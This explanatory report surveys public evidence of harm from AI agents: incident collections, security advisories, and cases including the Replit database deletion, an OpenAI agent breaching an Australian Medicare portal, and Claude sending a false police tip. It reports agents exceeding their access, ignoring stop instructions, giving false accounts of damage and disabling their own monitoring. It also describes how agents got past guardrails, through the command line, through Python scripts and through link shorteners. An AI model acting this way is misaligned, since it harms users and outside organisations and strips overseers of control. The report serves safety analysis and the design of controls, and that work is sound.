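Public evidence of harm from AI agents rarely includes the total number of actions checked, so it usually can't provide an error rate like the one Utah's physicians can calculate for the prescriptions they review. The evidence consists of users' posts about lost files, vendors' notices about flaws they have fixed, and occasional disclosures by companies and governments. Researchers have gathered some of it into three collections. A few cases have enough published detail to trace what the agent could reach, what failed to stop it, and what happened next.

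### 290 reports of damaged or leaked files

Before building their filesystem YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing files. They found 205 on GitHub and the rest on social media, product forums, blogs and the US national vulnerability database. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

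Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. The researchers read 100 reports to define their labels, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output by hand.

Agents wrongly wrote to files in 44% of the 207 accidents and demonstrated attacks, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42%. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also shorthand for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead.

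| Source of the failure | Reports | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | It took an action the user did not intend (130) or did not follow an explicit instruction (56) |
| The software around the model | 218 | Its guardrails failed (147), or its fixed rules were too loose or too strict for the task (130) |
| The user | 105 | They had switched on automatic approval (80) or approved a request that didn't show its effect (31) |

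Many reports have more than one cause, so the rows add up to more than 290. The software row may also be inflated, because 132 of the 290 reports describe an attack or a weakness, and people tend to publish those when they have found a gap in a guardrail.

The most common guardrail failure, in 77 reports, was a lack of complete mediation. The software applied its rules to its own tools for reading and writing files but not to the command line, so an agent that could not open a file with those tools could open it from the command line. In another 52 reports, the software judged a command by its wording. A filter that blocks the usual delete command does not stop a short Python program from deleting the same file.

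Explicit instructions also failed in two ways. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction that was still in its input. In 28, the software had dropped the instruction when it condensed a long session. A model that follows instructions more reliably would help only with the first problem.

Only 21 reports involved prompt injection, the attack that dominates the security literature. The true number may be higher, because victims of a successful attack may never find out. In 8% of the cases where the user's awareness was known, the user never noticed the harm. Security researchers reported those cases, which typically involved silent theft of credentials.

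Where the report showed whether the data could be recovered, 40% of cases involved permanent loss, either total (23%) or partial (17%). Partial losses included work the user had not yet saved to version control. Recovery was easy in 31% of cases and took substantial effort in 29%. Where the agent's reaction to the damage was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%.

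### Seventeen approvals that covered the wrong thing

A security advisory is a notice in which a vendor describes a flaw and names the version that fixes it. While developing his formal account of approvals, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 advisories about three products: Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; Claude Code; and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. He set his selection rules before reading the advisories. Each had to name a fixed version, an approval or standing rule, and a lasting effect outside what that approval or rule covered. He excluded advisories about forged approvals or effects that never had an approval, as well as four that a reader could reasonably interpret another way.

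In 12 of the 17 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval was sound when given but stayed in effect after the facts behind it changed.

| Product | What someone approved | What the product ran | Had anything changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A command shown on screen | The command with hidden arguments | No |
| OpenClaw | A file transfer | The transfer on a different machine | No |
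| Claude Code | A plugin at one exact version | The latest code on a branch with the same name | No |
| OpenClaw | Running a script | The script after someone had rewritten it | Yes |
| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The action after the operator had tightened the policy | Yes |

Checking just before each action whether anything has changed since approval could catch the cases in the last two rows. It would not catch those in the first three, where nothing changed and the approval was wrong for the action from the start. The vendors classed four of the five changed cases as time-of-check to time-of-use faults, and none of the other 12.

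The ratio of 12 to 5 is less informative than it looks because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, whose maintainers may publish more of their flaws than other vendors do. An advisory also shows only that software in use had a flaw, not that anyone lost anything through it. Most of the fixes add a check on one fact at the moment of execution, so later advisories could concern other facts that are still unchecked.

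The problem extends beyond agents. Santos-Grueiro also cites a case in which Jenkins, a program that builds and releases software automatically, rebuilt a script after someone had revoked its approval.

### Thirteen complaints about stop controls

Khan looked for evidence that the faults he had measured in agent frameworks also affect their users. He searched the frameworks' public issue trackers, read each promising thread in full, and counted only those in which a control for pausing or stopping an agent had failed. He found thirteen, in the trackers for LangGraph, its JavaScript version and LlamaIndex.

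Six reports concern work that an agent repeated after a pause. Five concern workflows with several approvals pending at once. The other two concern cancellation. In one of them, a LlamaIndex program ran to completion after its user had cancelled it, as also happened in Khan's own test.

Khan's most serious laboratory finding was that an action could take effect while a person was still deciding whether to approve it. None of the 13 reports describes this happening. The five about pending approvals come closest, because they describe the lack of a mechanism to keep approvals separate. A LangGraph maintainer filed one of those five. Khan suggests that an operator might never learn that an action had gone out early, or might blame the tool. That is possible, but the laboratory tests are still the only direct evidence of this fault.

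His results also depended heavily on where he searched. A wider search of all six frameworks' trackers produced 130 candidates, but only two met his standard. He calls the total a lower bound and does not estimate a rate.

### Why reports don't give a failure rate

The number of reports in a collection depends on much more than how often agents fail:

published reports = actions × failure rate × share noticed × share reported

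Researchers then find only some of the published reports. None of the three collections gives the number of actions or either share, so nobody can calculate the failure rate from them. Zhong and colleagues have 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub's Copilot. Claude Code might be more dangerous, or it might have more users, do riskier work or have a busier public tracker.

The same problem affects the finding that 40% of losses were irreversible. If users reported every permanent loss but only one in five repairable losses, a true share of about 12% would appear as 40% in the collection. Silent leaks bias the figure downward, because nobody can take back a stolen password and often nobody reports the theft.

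Tests with a fixed number of runs give a rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the rate applies to those conditions and not to, for example, an agent that handles customer refunds.

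TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that the model created fake online identities to try to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. Agents can therefore target the outside approvers who are meant to serve as a safeguard.

Even a company with all its own records can find incidents hard to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. The scan found three in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A fourth turned up in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million would not be a meaningful failure rate, because 98% of those transcripts did not pass a first filter for signs of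 internet access.

In all four cases, Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude's own understanding of its environment could not have served as a boundary, because that understanding was wrong.

### The Replit database, July 2025

Nobody can rerun a real incident with a different control in place, so any judgement about what would have prevented it is an inference from the published facts.

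SaaStr, a business community for software founders, was on the ninth day of an 11-day project on Replit, a platform where an agent builds software from a user's descriptions. The user had repeatedly ordered a code freeze. According to UT Austin's lecture, the agent then ran a command that changed the structure of the live database, and the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies disappeared.

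The agent used a credential that worked on both the development and live databases. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, so nothing outside the model could block the command. No person saw the exact change before it ran. The only record of what had happened was the agent's own account, which correctly reported the deletion but wrongly stated that "Rollback is impossible in this case". A restore then worked.

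Separate credentials for the development and live databases would probably have helped most. If the agent's credential had worked only on the development database, the command would have failed on the live one, however the agent interpreted the freeze and whether or not anyone was watching. A freeze enforced in code would also have blocked every change to the live database, but only until a person lifted it.

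An approval gate is less certain to help, because the command "npm run db:push" looks routine unless the approval request also lists the tables and records at risk.

The records were recovered because a backup existed and someone tried it despite what the agent had said. A user who believed the agent might have spent weeks rebuilding records that were still available.

### The inbox that an agent kept emptying

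Yan opens her study of permission rules with a case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and it did not stop when she told it to.

The agent had authority to delete mail, limited only by two natural-language instructions, first to wait for permission and then to stop. The user noticed the deletions while they were happening, but this did not give her control. Yan does not explain why the agent disregarded the first instruction. Zhong and colleagues' reports suggest that it may have ignored the instruction or that the instruction may have dropped out of its input.

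A check at the mail service, or in a program between it and the agent, would probably have held the first deletion until she approved it. A narrower permission, which let the agent move messages to the bin but not empty it, might have been simpler still. Many mail services keep deleted messages there for some weeks, so the user can recover any that the agent deletes by mistake.

After the instruction to stop failed, the right response was to revoke the agent's access at the mail service rather than send another instruction. Revocation would have blocked new deletions without the agent's cooperation.

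### The Australian Medicare portal, June 2026

Replit's agent and the inbox agent misused access they had been given, but the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website had no such access.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament, OpenAI was using an internal agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way in.

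OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, in an email that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. The agent had also read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the government said the agent accessed both public and non-public files, which is compatible with OpenAI's account.

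The slowest part was telling anyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw is real | 88 |
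| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies learn of it | 92 |

Nothing raised an alarm in June, and OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The late discovery explains the first 54 days of the delay but not the next 29, when OpenAI had a record of the incident and Services Australia did not know that strangers could run commands on its server. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it.

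Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised. Services Australia began repairs while it was still investigating the email. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the case has strengthened its argument for an AI safety law in 2027.

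Short-lived credentials and revocation would not have helped here, because the agent used no credential that Services Australia had issued. The server's own enforcement point had failed. OpenAI's place to apply a control was the agent's internet connection, but a simple rule might not have been enough. The task was to research medical spending, so a list of permitted websites could easily have included a public statistics portal.

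The failed attempt at the first institute suggests that a circuit breaker would be a better control. If it counted attempts to reach non-public data, it could have paused the run before the agent moved on to Medicare. Whether it would have tripped depends on how many attempts the agent made and how they looked from outside. A person reviewing the pause would also have learned of the problem in June.

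OpenAI's email notification reached an inbox that staff checked once a day, and they first saw it almost 36 hours later. A company that runs agents on the internet can reduce such delays by setting a deadline for warning anyone its agents harm and by telephoning a named security contact.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts a set of smaller incidents into four kinds. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. The last column is inference.

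| What Claude did | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | No live connection, or a proxy that admits only expected kinds of request |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Approval before the agent sends any form |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | A rule that ends the attempt when a site refuses access |
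| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages | A check on the page's final address, not just the one requested |

The last row resembles the command filters in Zhong and colleagues' reports. A short link can redirect to a different address, so a limit on the requested address can fail to block the page the agent receives.

Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less serious than its earlier security incidents. Outsiders have little information with which to check this assessment because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request. The company notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

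On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's assignment was to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage to the investigation. But CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not tell the police where the tip came from until 7 October, 81 days later. The delay was almost the same as in the Medicare case.

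Nobody had chosen that page or that task, so nobody had considered that the form led to detectives and a grieving family. A tip line has to accept messages from anyone, and requiring a credential would have turned away real witnesses, so only the agent's operator could have put a check in front of the form. Anthropic could probably have run the same exercise on saved copies of webpages, where pressing "submit" would have reached nobody.

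*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after these cases. This is the firmest boundary in any of the cases, since an agent with no connection cannot send a form. It may make the evaluations less realistic. A shop cannot cut off its refund agent in the same way, because the agent has to reach the payment company to issue refunds.

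A second change is closer to what a business could use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that watches for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the monitor flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor might still miss a case like the Philadelphia tip, in which the agent filled in an ordinary form on a page it had been sent to.

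Such a monitor also has to be one that the agent cannot alter. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.
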